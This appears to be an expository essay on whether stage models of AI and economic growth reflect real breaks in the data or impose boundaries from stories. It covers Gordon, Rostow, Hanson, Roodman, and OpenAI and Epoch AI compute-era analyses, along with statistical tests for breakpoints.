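# Stage models of AI progress: found in the data or imposed by stories

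## What a stage model claims, and how one can arise

A stage model divides a process into ordered phases and claims that the phases differ in kind, or in the rule that governs change within them. AI forecasters often use such models when they describe an era of large models, a deployment phase, or a takeoff, which is a period when AI progress becomes much faster, usually because AI speeds up AI research. Some scenarios, such as *AI 2027*, assign dates to a series of stages. A boundary is the date or level at which one stage ends and the next begins. Some boundaries come from measurements, while others may come from the structure of a story the forecaster had in mind before looking at any measurements. The finished chart often looks the same in both cases.

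### One curve, two readings

Economists have the same difficulty with income per person. Gordon (2012), in *Is U.S. Economic Growth Over?*, divides the history of growth into three industrial revolutions: steam and railways, from inventions made between 1750 and 1830; electricity, the internal combustion engine and running water, from 1870 to 1900; and computers, from about 1960. He credits the second with some eighty years of fairly rapid productivity growth, up to 1972, and the third with only a short revival between 1996 and 2004. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, describes income per person in the United States as a single line, rising at roughly 2 percent a year for 150 years. In a passage quoted in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), Jones concludes that electric light, antibiotics, transistors and the internet, which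 all arrived during that period, apparently did not change the long-run rate.

Gordon's series goes back to 1300 and follows Britain until 1906 and the United States after that, while Jones's covers only the United States. But the two men hardly disagree about the average. Gordon's figure for American growth from 1860 to 2007 is 1.9 percent a year. They disagree about whether the departures from the average matter. By Gordon's figures, income per person doubled in the 28 years from 1929 to 1957, or about 2.5 percent growth a year. At a steady 2 percent, it would have taken 35 years. That half-point difference looks like a tall step on a chart of growth rates, but only a slight bulge in a straight line on a chart of income levels with a ratio scale.

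Gordon's dates come from the inventions. He fixes the timing of the three revolutions first and then uses it to interpret the growth figures. The match is imperfect. Growth was slow from 1906 to 1928, just when electricity, cars and plumbing were spreading through American cities, and Gordon calls this a puzzle that may reflect measurement problems. He also calls 1870 a "natural break point", on the grounds that the Civil War was over, the railway had crossed the continent and the manufacturing census had just begun. Those are good reasons to start a chapter in 1870. They are not evidence that growth changed in 1870. (Gordon may still be right about the slowdown after 1972, which does show in the growth figures.)

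### Milestones, slopes, levels and drivers

Arguments about stages often confuse four different things. One is a milestone, which is a named event or ability, such as a product launch, and need not be visible on any curve. An example is OpenAI's release in September 2024 of o1-preview, an early reasoning model. A reasoning model is a language model trained to produce a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers.

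A change in slope is a lasting change in the growth rate, while a jump in level is a single shift after which growth continues at the old rate. Let *y* be the logarithm of the growing quantity, *t* the time and *T* the date of the suspected boundary. Before *T*, *y* = *a* + *bt*. After *T*, *y* = *a* + *bt* + *c* + *d*(*t* − *T*), where *c* is the jump in level and *d* is the change in slope. If either *c* or *d* differs from zero, the series has a structural break, meaning that a different trend fits the later data better than a continuation of the earlier one.

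The difference matters a lot to a forecaster because a change in growth rate compounds and a jump does not. If a quantity grows fivefold a year, a sudden tenfold jump puts it about 17 months ahead of trend, and it is still about 17 months ahead ten years later. If growth instead rises from fourfold to fivefold a year, the quantity is 25% larger after one year than it would have been, and more than nine times as large after ten.

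Last, what drives the process can change without any break in the curve. Conversable Economist suggests that each of the great inventions in Jones's history may have been needed just to keep growth at 2 percent. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) formalize this idea for AI. They treat a model's ability as the product of two S-curves, which rise fast and then flatten, one for the underlying language model and one for reasoning. The second curve is still climbing while the first flattens, so the product can look like a single exponential throughout the transition. It levels off only when no new curve takes over. Their data end in November 2025, and they concede that data alone cannot rule out either this model or a plain exponential.

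Conversely, the growth rate of a total can change even if each of its parts grows at a steady rate. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, plots the combined revenue of frontier AI companies on a logarithmic scale, where it looks like steady exponential growth. But the yearly growth rate rose from 3.2-fold in 2024 to 4.7-fold in 2025 and an annualised 8-fold in early 2026. Todd attributes this to Anthropic's rising share of the total, since Anthropic has been growing tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold.

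A stage model needs a change of slope or a change of driver, because only these alter the rule or the kind of process. A jump in level doesn't change the rule, and a milestone can only name a boundary that has been established some other way. A change of driver alone is harder to show because it may not appear in the curve. The evidence then has to come from elsewhere, such as records of what developers spent money on.

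### Four answers to where stages come from

In the simplest account, analysts find the stages in data, so someone who had never heard the story would put the boundary in the same place. The research organisation Epoch AI most clearly holds this view. Its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its capabilities index began to rise about 90 percent faster in April 2024, and that a second measure, METR's time horizon, sped up by 40 percent in October 2024. The two measures agree on the year, but their dates are six months apart. This is decent evidence that the pace changed, but weak evidence that any particular launch caused the change. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, raises this problem. A fit there puts the start of the faster trend in February or March 2024, half a year before o1-preview, and several models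 without built-in reasoning already lie on the faster line.

A less flattering explanation is that forecasters impose stages by starting with a story that has a turning point and then choosing a date for it. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) come close to this charge in a review of 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI. One of those papers separates the short term from the long term at the moment when AI entities would acquire self-consciousness. The reviewers object that this uses sentience to divide history into a "before" and an "after" although nobody has shown that machines can have it. But they are objecting to speculation, which is not quite the same as taking the stages from a story. Showing that the story came first requires evidence about the order in which the forecaster worked.

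Stages can also be conventions, which people adopt because a long process is easier to discuss and plan for in pieces. Gordon calls his three revolutions a "useful organizing principle". *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) proposes its eras "tentatively". A convention can be more or less useful but cannot be false, and it does harm when later readers mistake it for a finding.

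Finally, rules and expectations can make a stage real. Suppose a law attaches heavy duties to every model above a certain size. Developers then have a reason to stop just below that size, and a gap opens in the data at the legal threshold. Investors who expect a boom can likewise fund one. *AI Narrative Breakdown* (Rehak, 2025) argues more generally that narratives about AI affect how people design, use and regulate it. Bareis and colleagues argue that talk of catastrophe is already becoming policy, and they cite SB 1047, a Californian safety bill that the governor vetoed. Both arguments are about narratives in general, so anyone who claims that expectations created a particular boundary still has to show the expectation, the action it led to and the later change in the data.

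These answers can overlap. A forecaster might choose a date for convenience, later find that the trend bends near it, and then see a regulator write the date into law.

### Narrative templates and narrative bias

A narrative template is a ready-made story shape that a writer uses to arrange events, such as rise, crisis and transformation, or spring and winter. Narrative bias is the tendency to judge an account more probable because it makes a coherent story. For example, "progress will slow" must be at least as probable as "progress will slow, investors will panic, and a breakthrough will follow", because the longer forecast includes the shorter one. Yet the longer forecast can feel more likely because each event seems to explain the next.

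In *The Black Swan* (2007), Nassim Nicholas Taleb gave the best-known account of the underlying mistake, which he called the "narrative fallacy". He argues that people have trouble looking at a sequence of facts without adding an explanation, partly because a story is easier to remember and repeat than a list of unconnected events. These explanations make the past seem less random than it was and the future more predictable than it is. He recommends trusting experiments over stories.

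The historian Hayden White argued in *Metahistory* (1973) that events in a chronicle come one after another, with no beginning, climax or end, and that historians supply these by giving the events a plot. He called this "emplotment" and thought historians had a small stock of plots to choose from: romance, tragedy, comedy and satire. On White's reading, Michelet wrote the French Revolution as a romance and Tocqueville wrote it as a tragedy, and more facts would not have settled which plot was right.

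Taleb treats the story as an error that better method can reduce. White thinks every history has a plot, so finding one in a stage model proves very little. On his view, it is better to test whether the boundary between stages survives a change of plot. Gordon's slowdown after 1972 would still be in the growth figures if he had written about progress instead of exhaustion. No figures mark the moment at which machines become self-conscious, so an author can put it wherever it suits the story.

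### The measures, and fitting one line against two

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that a developer uses to train a model. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* puts GPT-3 (2020) at about 3 × 10²³ FLOP and GPT-4 (2023) at about 2 × 10²⁵. According to Epoch AI (2026), the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. These figures measure an input to training, not what the models can do.

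The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) attempts to measure the output. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes a single score built from nearly 40 benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models. The method estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together, so it can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. The score's weak point is its units, which *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, likens to IQ points. Modelling assumptions determine the size of a point, and a ten-point gain low on the scale need not be the same improvement as a ten-point gain high on it.

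METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, has a measure with more natural units. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR runs the model on many tasks with known human completion times and fits a curve in which the probability of success is σ(β(log *h* − log *t*)). Here *t* is the human time for the task, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. The probability is one half when *t* equals *h*, so *h* is the 50% horizon. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds on about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, but it does not necessarily work for two hours itself.

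To look for a boundary in any of these series, an analyst compares one straight line fitted to the logarithm of the data with two lines that meet or break at some date. Two lines always fit at least as well as one because they have more parameters, so the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) adds a penalty for each parameter. For an ordinary least-squares fit, BIC is *n* ln(RSS/*n*) + *k* ln *n*, where *n* is the number of data points, RSS the sum of squared errors and *k* the number of parameters. Lower is better. When Epoch AI fitted the compute of all notable models from 2010 to May 2024, a single line scored 1351.9 and a line with a kink 1358.1, so the single line was better. Among models that ranked in the top ten by compute at release, the single line scored 239.3 and the kinked one 201.4, with the kink, a slowdown, in early 2018. Whether Epoch AI found a boundary thus depended on which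 models it counted.

Searching for the date of a break can also mislead, because the best of many candidate dates will look impressive even in random data. *TasteVal* (2026), a study that compares the research judgement of AI systems with that of human experts, tries a break at every release date that leaves at least three models on each side and keeps the strongest. To check the result, it repeats the search on 3,000 artificial series that contain no break. For two of its scores, the strongest candidate fell on the same day, 11 December 2025. The study adopted two lines, split at that date, for one score. For the other, about 12 percent of the artificial series produced a candidate as strong, so the study kept a single line.

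Even a careful test of this kind assumes that any change happens on a particular date. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* acknowledges that its method looks for a single breakpoint and that real accelerations might be more continuous. Fitting two lines to a smoothly bending curve still produces a date, and the statistical method, rather than a story, has then imposed the boundary. A safer test includes smooth curves and scores every candidate on data not used to fit it. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) did this with eight candidates on four metrics. On three of the metrics, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best, but several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the evidence is stronger for a speed-up than for an abrupt one.

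### What depends on the answer

If a boundary between stages is real, a forecaster should leave out the data from before it. In Epoch AI's figures for top-ten models, a single trend fitted from 2010 to 2024 grows 5.3-fold a year, while a trend that allows for the slowdown grows 4.2-fold a year after 2018. Over five years, forecasts based on these two rates would come to differ by a factor of about three.

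An imposed boundary also leads people to leave out relevant data, which makes their estimates less precise. Using data from 2010 onward, Epoch AI estimated with 90 percent confidence that the growth rate for notable models was between 3.7- and 4.6-fold a year. With only the models released after February 2022, the range widened to between 1.5- and 11.8-fold. Anyone who declared a new era in early 2022, without a break to justify it, would have had a range too wide to be much use for forecasting.

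Whether people can get early warning of a new stage depends on what causes it. If training for reasoning caused the 2024 speed-up, returns to that training should fall before the overall trend slows, and people can watch for that. A boundary date taken from a plot offers no such warning, because nothing in the world has to change on that date. A boundary set by convention offers none either, though it may still help people plan. If a law or a shared expectation created the boundary, the forecast holds only as long as that law or expectation lasts.

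## Economic growth: Rostow's take-off and Hanson's growth modes

The economic historian W. W. Rostow and the economist Robin Hanson both divided economic growth into stages and gave numbers that other people could check. Rostow's stages cover single countries over a century or two, while Hanson's cover the whole world over two million years. The data on Rostow's countries were good enough to provide evidence against his stages, but most of the data for the period Hanson covers are too poor to support or contradict his.

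### Rostow's five stages

In *The Stages of Economic Growth*, Rostow (1960) sorts all societies into five categories. In a traditional society, pre-Newtonian science and technology limit how much people can produce. The second category, the preconditions for take-off, is a long period in which a society builds roads, banks and a working central state. In the take-off, which lasts two or three decades, steady growth becomes normal. The drive to maturity spreads modern technology through the rest of the economy and ends about sixty years after the take-off began. The last category is the age of high mass-consumption, when industry turns to goods such as cars and household appliances.

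Rostow began with the take-off and later added the other stages around it. *Historical growth modelling*, a textbook chapter, traces the term to a book he published in 1952, where it meant a rise in the volume and productivity of investment that leads to a sustained increase in income per person. His 1956 article had three stages, and his 1960 book, subtitled *A Non-Communist Manifesto*, had five. He offered the five-stage sequence as a replacement for Marx's, in which feudalism gives way to capitalism and capitalism to communism.

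Rostow's numerical test for a take-off was that investment should rise from 5 percent or less of national income to more than 10 percent. He also required fast growth in at least one large manufacturing industry, and institutions that could make use of it. He justified the investment figures by assuming that it takes $3.50 of new capital to add a dollar to yearly output. An economy that invests a share *i* of its income then grows at *i*/3.5 a year. If population grows by 1 to 1.5 percent a year, the country must invest between 3.5 and 5.25 percent of its income just to keep income per person from falling. To raise income per person by 2 percent a year, it must invest between 10.5 and 12.25 percent.

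Boianovsky, a historian of economic thought, notes that Rostow's threshold is similar to W. Arthur Lewis's 1954 claim that a rise in saving and investment was the "central fact" of development. So Rostow got the threshold from growth theory, not from a bend in any country's records. He dated the take-offs mostly from industrial history, such as the cotton boom in Britain and railway building in France, Germany and the United States. His dates, all of which he called tentative, were 1783–1802 for Britain, 1830–60 for France, 1843–60 for the United States, 1850–73 for Germany, 1868–90 for Sweden and 1878–1900 for Japan.

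### Kuznets's test

Simon Kuznets helped create modern national income statistics. In *Notes on the Take-Off* (1963), he called Rostow's sequence a "gloss" on the difference between modern and traditional growth. He did not dispute that difference, but he regretted that Rostow had not spelled out what makes growth modern, and he doubted that modern growth began in a distinct stage of twenty or thirty years.

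Kuznets compared Rostow's take-off dates with the long-run estimates of national product and capital formation then available for several countries. If Rostow was right, the investment share should at least double during the take-off, and growth in national product should rise from about 1.4 to 2.9 percent a year, based on Rostow's own ratio of capital to output. Kuznets found neither jump. Investment shares had risen gradually, often over a much longer period than the take-off, and he concluded that the evidence did not support Rostow.

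Sweden is a good example because Rostow took his Swedish figures from Kuznets, who later became his critic. In *International Differences in Capital Formation and Financing*, Kuznets (1955) had estimated net investment at 3.5 percent of national product in the 1860s, 5.3 percent in the 1870s, 6.6 percent in the 1880s, 8.1 percent in the 1890s and 11.6 percent in the decade after that. The share nearly doubled during Rostow's take-off, but it passed 10 percent only after 1900, a decade after the take-off had supposedly ended, and it rose almost as fast after the take-off as during it.

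Rostow kept his dates but replied that national totals were the wrong place to look. He argued that growth starts in a few leading sectors, and that the take-off consists of their surge and its effects on other industries. The reply has some merit, because a new industry can grow very fast before it is big enough to affect the total much. An industry that makes up 2 percent of the economy and grows by 10 percent in a year adds only 0.2 points to national growth. But without national totals, the theory loses the test that had made it checkable. Most decades of the nineteenth century had some very fast-growing industry, so a historian who can choose the industry afterwards can find a take-off in many of those decades.

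Later work on Britain, Rostow's earliest case, made the start of growth look more gradual. Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole, in *British Economic Growth 1688–1959* (1962), estimated that national output grew by about 0.7 percent a year from 1760 to 1780, 2.1 percent from 1780 to 1801, and 3.1 percent from 1801 to 1831, a trebling close to Rostow's date of 1783. Nicholas Crafts, in *British Economic Growth during the Industrial Revolution* (1985), gave cotton and other fast-growing industries less weight and got about 0.7, 1.3 and 2.0 percent for the same periods. He also put investment at about 6 percent of output in 1760, 8 percent in 1801 and nearly 12 percent in 1831. So the British investment share doubled, as Rostow said, but it took seventy years instead of twenty. Growth sped up on both sets of figures, but Crafts's figures show no short stage in which most of the change happened.

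### Hanson's growth modes

Rostow's stages differ in what people do in them. In Hanson (2000), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, the stages differ mainly in speed. Each mode has its own constant growth rate. A new mode starts as a tiny part of the economy that grows faster than the rest, and eventually it is so large that the whole economy grows at its pace. In the simplest version, world product in year *t* is a sum of exponentials:

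*W*(*t*) = *c*₁ · 2^(*t*/*d*₁) + *c*₂ · 2^(*t*/*d*₂) + …

Here each *d* is a mode's doubling time and each *c* sets its size in year zero. Hanson also tried a more flexible rule, constant elasticity of substitution (CES), which combines two modes *x* and *y* as (*x*^*a* + *y*^*a*)^(1/*a*). When *a* = 1, this is the plain sum. A larger *a* makes the switch to the faster mode more abrupt, and an *a* near zero makes it very slow. He fitted both versions to 54 estimates of world product since two million BC.

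| Mode | Doubling time (plain sum) | Largest from | Doubling time (CES) | Largest from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2,000,000 BC | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BC |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BC | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | none | none |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 |

The number of stages depends on the rule for combining them. With a plain sum, Hanson needed four modes, because three fitted visibly worse. But he could not identify the mode with the 58-year doubling time, which seemed only to slow the transition from farming to industry. He preferred a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) version, which has the same number of free parameters, a squared error 8.5 percent lower, and only the three modes historians already discussed. An 8.5 percent improvement is slight on data this rough, so he may have chosen this version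 partly because it matched the familiar story.

Hanson also compared his modes with a single accelerating curve, which had an average error of 10 percent, against 1.8 percent for the plain sum. The sum has more parameters, but it would still come out ahead after a penalty for the extra ones if the errors were independent. The errors are correlated, however. Hanson reports that the main ones look like fluctuations lasting 500 to 1,500 years, so neighbouring data points tend to miss in the same direction, and the 54 points carry much less information than 54 independent points would.

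To forecast the next mode, Hanson looked at how far the doubling time had shrunk at each earlier transition. The farming economy doubled 246 times faster than the hunting economy, and the industrial economy 144 times faster than the farming one. For a third ratio, he used the maximum brain size of animals, which had doubled about every 34 million years, 152 times more slowly than the hunting economy. Dividing the industrial economy's doubling time of 6.3 years by each ratio gives a next doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks, which Hanson called a "remarkably precise estimate".

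The precision comes from a sample of three, one of which is not about an economy. It also depends on the CES rule, since the same method applied to the plain sum gives anything from 18 days to four years. The timing is no more certain. If the industrial mode lasted for as many doublings of world product as hunting or farming did, the next mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996, before Hanson wrote the paper. His forecast also changed as he revised the model. In *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998), Hanson expected a doubling time of between one month and four years. By May 2000 he expected weeks, and in his December 2000 version he expected days, though he added that the record only "weakly suggests" this.

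In the CES version of the model, industry overtakes farming in 2020, when the world's growth rate is halfway between those of the two modes. The world economy should then be doubling every 12.5 years, with growth still speeding up. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020) reports that world product took 19 years to double, from 2000 to 2019. These later data count against the model's 6.3-year doubling time for industry, which is the starting point for its forecast of a mode that doubles in weeks.

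### Growth that rises with scale

The main rival account has no stages. Michael Kremer argued in 1993 that a larger population has more ideas, which let the world support a still larger population, so growth speeds up as population rises. In Roodman's notation, a quantity *y* grows at the rate *s* · *y*^*B*. Growth is exponential if *B* is zero, but if *B* is above zero, each doubling takes less time than the one before. With *B* = 0.55, a doubling that takes 100 years is followed by one of 68 years and another of 47. The infinite series of doublings takes about 315 years in total, so the curve reaches infinity on a definite date. Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve of this kind to world population in 1960 and put the date at Friday, 13 November 2026. Population growth has instead slowed to about 1 percent a year.

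The AI researcher Paul Christiano argues for this reading in *Hyperbolic growth* with a list of doubling times. The doubling of world output that ended in the year 1000 took 1,000 years, and the next four took 600, 200, 100 and 40 years. The biggest relative drop, from 600 years to 200, came with the doubling that ended in 1765, before Rostow's British take-off had begun. The doubling time kept falling, to 15 years in 1975, but has since lengthened to 20 or more, which doesn't fit the expectation that growth will keep speeding up.

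Roodman added random shocks to the equation and fitted it to world product since 10,000 BC. He estimated *B* at 0.55, and his median date for infinity was 2047. He takes the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than the past two centuries suggest, and does not expect infinite output. Most of the historical figures fall close to the middle of the range his model predicts, but the misses have a pattern that independent shocks would not produce. Output climbs steadily through the predicted range in 1820, 1870 and 1913, and falls steadily within it after 1960.

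In an online discussion, *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, Roodman reported that when the model was fitted only to data up to 1700, the predicted probability of output at least as high as in 1820 was about 0.1. He accepted that growth may speed up in episodes. But a one-in-ten event is fairly weak evidence for the best-documented boundary in economic history.

Roodman's model also relies on a boundary. He prefers to leave out the estimates from before 10,000 BC, partly because he regards the birth of language, some 40,000 to 50,000 years ago, as a structural break. That break comes from an account of human evolution, and the growth series has far too few early points to show it. In a version that keeps the earlier estimates, an economy that starts a million years ago has a 98 percent chance of never exploding, whereas in his preferred version, which starts in 10,000 BC,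 an explosion is almost certain.

### How the ancient figures were made

Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, objects that the data cannot settle the question, mainly because most of the early figures are close to guesswork. He found very little support for the claim that the growth rate rose in proportion to the size of the economy from the start of farming until the twentieth century. A single shift around the Industrial Revolution fits the data at least as well.

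For the distant past, researchers usually multiply an assumed population density by an assumed inhabited area. The ecologist Edward Deevey estimated a population of one million in 300,000 BC by multiplying 0.012 people per square kilometre by 85 million square kilometres. Hanson distrusted Deevey's figures and replaced them with two others, including Kenneth Weiss's 1984 estimate of half a million people. Roodman multiplied the density and area in Weiss's paper and got 9.65 million, and Weiss readily assumed that the paper contained an error. The corrected figure is no more believable, since it is more than twice the population that Roodman uses for 10,000 BC.

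The growth rate of Hanson's hunting mode is supposed to hold for two million years, but it depends on two early estimates, at least one of which is probably a mistake. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* reports that its overall conclusions do not seem sensitive to population figures from before 10,000 BC, but Hanson's hunting mode depends on them entirely. In *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson calls the data on the animal, forager and early farming eras "pretty poor".

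There are more figures for the farming era, but not much more evidence behind them. As far as Garfinkel could tell, Kremer's population estimates for 10,000 to 400 BC all go back to one speculative paragraph in an older book. Kremer's table gives 7 million people in 4000 BC, 14 million in 3000 BC, 27 million in 2000 BC and 50 million in 1000 BC, which is close to a doubling every thousand years. Hanson's series includes these figures, and his farming mode has a doubling time of 860 or 909 years. If whoever made the estimates filled the gaps by assuming steady growth, the steady growth in Hanson's model comes from that assumption.

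The economist Brad De Long, whose output series Hanson used, had no direct measure of ancient income, so he estimated it from population growth. He found that between the early nineteenth century and about the Second World War, each extra percentage point of population growth went with $1,165 more income per person, and he applied this relationship as far back as a million BC. Any jump in the guessed population growth therefore also produces a jump in estimated income. Roodman compared the method with figures that the economic historian Angus Maddison published later. Between the years 1 and 1000, income per person rises from $404 to $494 by De Long's method but falls from $467 to $453 in Maddison's figures.

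De Long also multiplied growth between 1800 and 2000 by an extra factor of four, to allow for better and more varied products. Roodman points out that products had improved before 1800 too. Starting the adjustment in 1800 puts a bend in the series at the date when most people already expect one.

Roodman's own series has the same weakness in a milder form. Where he lacks figures for income per person before 1500, he assumes that it rose and fell with population. After the Black Death, average income in Europe probably rose because there were fewer people, but in his world series average income falls from $551 in 1300 to $541 in 1400. Writing about another dataset, he warns that filled-in values can add "spurious information content" when a researcher then models the same variable.

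Roodman tested whether errors in the old figures mattered. Raising or lowering all of them, with the largest changes to the oldest, moved *B* only between 0.49 and 0.62 and the median date only between 2043 and 2050. But this test shifts the ancient figures together, so it doesn't show the effect of a single one being badly wrong. Christiano, who is otherwise sympathetic to the smooth account, concedes that the apparent speed-up after the year 1 could vanish if the population estimate for that year were off by a factor of 1.5. Roodman borrows an uncertainty range of 75 percent in either direction for that date.

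Garfinkel ran his own regression on the population figures up to 1700. His range for the exponent was roughly −0.2 to 0.5, which includes zero, the value for steady exponential growth. He did not conclude that growth was exponential, because the data are too poor to support that conclusion either.

### What people use when the figures run out

With so little data, Garfinkel and Christiano argued largely about which account was more plausible before considering the data. Christiano favored the smooth account. It has fewer parameters, and he believed people take three separate exponentials seriously only because of "growth folklore" about the agricultural and industrial revolutions. He thought it inconsistent to dismiss ancient population figures as guesswork and then rely on folklore of the same quality.

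Garfinkel granted part of this in his replies to Christiano. He said he favoured distinct phases largely because foraging, farming and industrial societies seemed so different to him in their energy sources, literacy, institutions and research. He admitted that this could amount to "seeing dividing lines where they don't exist". He also could not rule out a circular definition in the archaeological work. Some radiocarbon studies find that population surged in a region when intensive agriculture began there. If researchers identify intensive agriculture by the surge, the surge cannot also be evidence that intensive agriculture began a new stage.

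Christiano added that a long list of differences makes a sudden break harder to explain, unless something made them all change together. Garfinkel answered with the economic historian Robert Allen's account of the Industrial Revolution, in which expanding trade raised English wages, high wages and cheap coal made labour-saving machines worth inventing, and the new industries supported more literacy and research. Historians can check each link against records of wages, coal prices and patents without knowing world output in 4000 BC. If the boundary between farming and industry is real, this kind of evidence about what drove growth can show it better than fitting another curve to De Long's numbers.

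The scale account also has some independent support. Athenarium's *The population-technology dynamic* quotes Kremer's comparison of regions that rising seas cut off from one another at the end of the last ice age. By the time Europeans reached them, the Americas had cities and elaborate calendars, mainland Australia had hunter-gatherers, and Tasmania, the smallest, lacked even the boomerang and bone tools. Larger regions had more advanced technology. With so few cases, geography could explain much of this pattern, and a link between population and technology would fit either steady acceleration or sudden steps.

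The choice between steps and a smooth curve may not matter much for forecasting. Roodman pointed out that Hanson's steps also get faster, and that a further mode could follow the next one within days, so the two models give much the same forecast. Garfinkel's single shift doesn't support that forecast, because if the Industrial Revolution was a one-off event, its size and date are very weak evidence about whether another is coming.

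## Eras of training compute

The figures for training compute are much better than those for ancient income, because researchers can reconstruct them from details that developers publish. For example, the developers of AlexNet, the neural network that won the ImageNet image-recognition contest in 2012, trained it on two graphics processors (GPUs) for five to six days. If the chips ran at a third of their top speed, as OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) assumes, they performed about 5.0 × 10¹⁷ operations. Multiplying the number of operations needed for each image by the number of images gives 4.7 × 10¹⁷. OpenAI aimed only for accuracy within a factor of two or three, which is good enough on a chart where models differ by factors of thousands or millions.

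Several groups have drawn boundaries between eras on charts of training compute since 2018. Each group included more models than the last, so readers can check which boundaries later groups found again.

### OpenAI's four eras, then two

OpenAI fitted its line to 15 well-known systems from AlexNet onward. Their compute doubled every 3.4 months, or about 11.5-fold a year, and grew more than 300,000-fold between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself to play Go. (The first version of the post gave 3.5 months, as AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018) records.)

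The post also divides the history into four eras. Before 2012, few researchers trained on GPUs. From 2012 to 2014 most results used one to eight GPUs, and from 2014 to 2016 the large projects used 10 to 100. In 2016 and 2017, new training methods and specialised chips let developers spread a single run over far more hardware. The eras differ in what drove the growth, as developers kept finding new ways to use more chips at once, but compute grew at the same rate throughout. The chart has one straight line through all its data, with no bend at any of these dates.

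In November 2019, OpenAI researchers added older systems, going back to the perceptron of 1959, and described two eras instead of four. Until 2012, compute doubled about every two years, in line with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at roughly that pace. After 2012, it doubled every 3.4 months. The older estimates are accurate only to within a factor of ten, but over half a century, an error that size is far too small to explain a sevenfold difference in doubling time.

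The date of the change is less certain. OpenAI's original data began with AlexNet in 2012 and the addendum added earlier years, so the boundary between the eras falls exactly where the two datasets join. Anyone who already considered AlexNet the start of modern AI would also have put the boundary there.

The addendum also compared the compute figures with the usual story of AI booms and "winters" and found little sign of either. The test was limited because it covered only systems that learn from data. It left out expert systems, which attracted a lot of investment before 2012.

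OpenAI thought it would be a mistake to be confident that the 3.4-month doubling trend would stop soon. Alex Lyzhov, in *AI and compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening* (2021), showed that it had stopped at about the time OpenAI published it. The compute of the largest models had doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, after doubling about ten times in the previous three years. Returning to the trend would have required training a model with about 100 times the compute of GPT-3, costing between $0.2 billion and $1.5 billion.

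The original measurement seems to have been sound. Sevilla and colleagues found a doubling time of 3.7 months when they analyzed 31 models from the same period. The speed-up was real, but the rate OpenAI used to define its modern era did not continue much beyond the period its data covered.

### Three eras in 2022

Sevilla and colleagues collected 123 notable systems from 1952 to 2022 and divided them as follows.

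| Era | Models in the fit | Doubling time | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre Deep Learning, 1952 to 2010 | 19 | 21.3 months | 17.0 to 29.3 |
| Deep Learning, from 2010 | 72 | 5.7 months | 4.3 to 9.0 |
| Large-Scale, from September 2015 | 16 | 9.9 months | 7.7 to 17.1 |

In this account, the Large-Scale Era runs alongside the Deep Learning Era after 2015 rather than replacing it, with a small group of very expensive models using about a hundred times as much training compute as the rest. The Large-Scale Era is an unusual stage because most of the field never entered it.

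The speed-up between the first two rows is as clear as it was in OpenAI's data, but the chart shows no visible jump that would date it. The doubling time afterwards is 5.6 months if the Deep Learning Era starts in 2010 and 5.7 months if it starts in 2012, the year AlexNet won its contest. Sevilla and colleagues therefore chose 2010 by judging from the history of the field when deep learning took hold. Researchers had trained image-recognition networks on GPUs by 2006, and around 2010 they built networks with nine hidden layers, one more than AlexNet had. Specialists in speech recognition were also turning to deep learning between 2009 and early 2012, before AlexNet's win.

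### How the large models became a group

The evidence for the other boundary is much weaker. Sevilla and colleagues say they first picked out the exceptional models by eye and then looked for a numerical rule that reproduced their choice. Under this rule, a model counts as large-scale if the logarithm of its compute is at least 0.76 standard deviations above the average for models released within two years of it.

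The cutoff of 0.76 standard deviations above the mean is low, since about 22 percent of values in an ordinary bell curve lie above it. From 2016 on, 20 of 83 models (24 percent) were above the cutoff, which is roughly what we would expect if there were no separate group. At the lowest cutoff tested, 0.54, 32 models were above it, compared with about 24 in a bell curve. There may therefore be some excess of models at the high end, but this is weak evidence for a second trend.

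If the large models were a different kind of project, there should also be a gap in training compute between them and the others. Sevilla and colleagues list 13 systems that could reasonably belong to either group, including OpenAI Five, DALL-E and Megatron-LM. That is a lot of borderline cases for a group of 20 large models.

They tested whether the cutoff mattered, and the doubling time of the large-scale group moved only from 10.3 to 11.6 months. This shows that the growth rate does not depend much on where the cutoff is, but not that the models should be divided into two groups at all. Separating the top slice of a single cloud of points will always produce a second trend above the first, even if the cutoff moves a little.

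They gave three reasons for their view. After they removed the large models, the rest stayed on the old trend, with a doubling time of 5.3 months before 2016 and 5.9 months after. Lyzhov had found that a single trend fitted to the years before 2018 failed to predict what came next. Companies had also begun to spend far more on a few projects than past trends suggested.

The evidence for a break in 2016 is weak, because a single trend fits all the models together nearly as well. Their doubling time was 5.3 months before 2016 and 6.7 months after, and the uncertainty ranges overlap heavily. Lyzhov's finding is hard to reconcile with a constant 3.4-month doubling time, but a single trend that slowed down would also explain it. Sevilla and colleagues consider this explanation but reject it.

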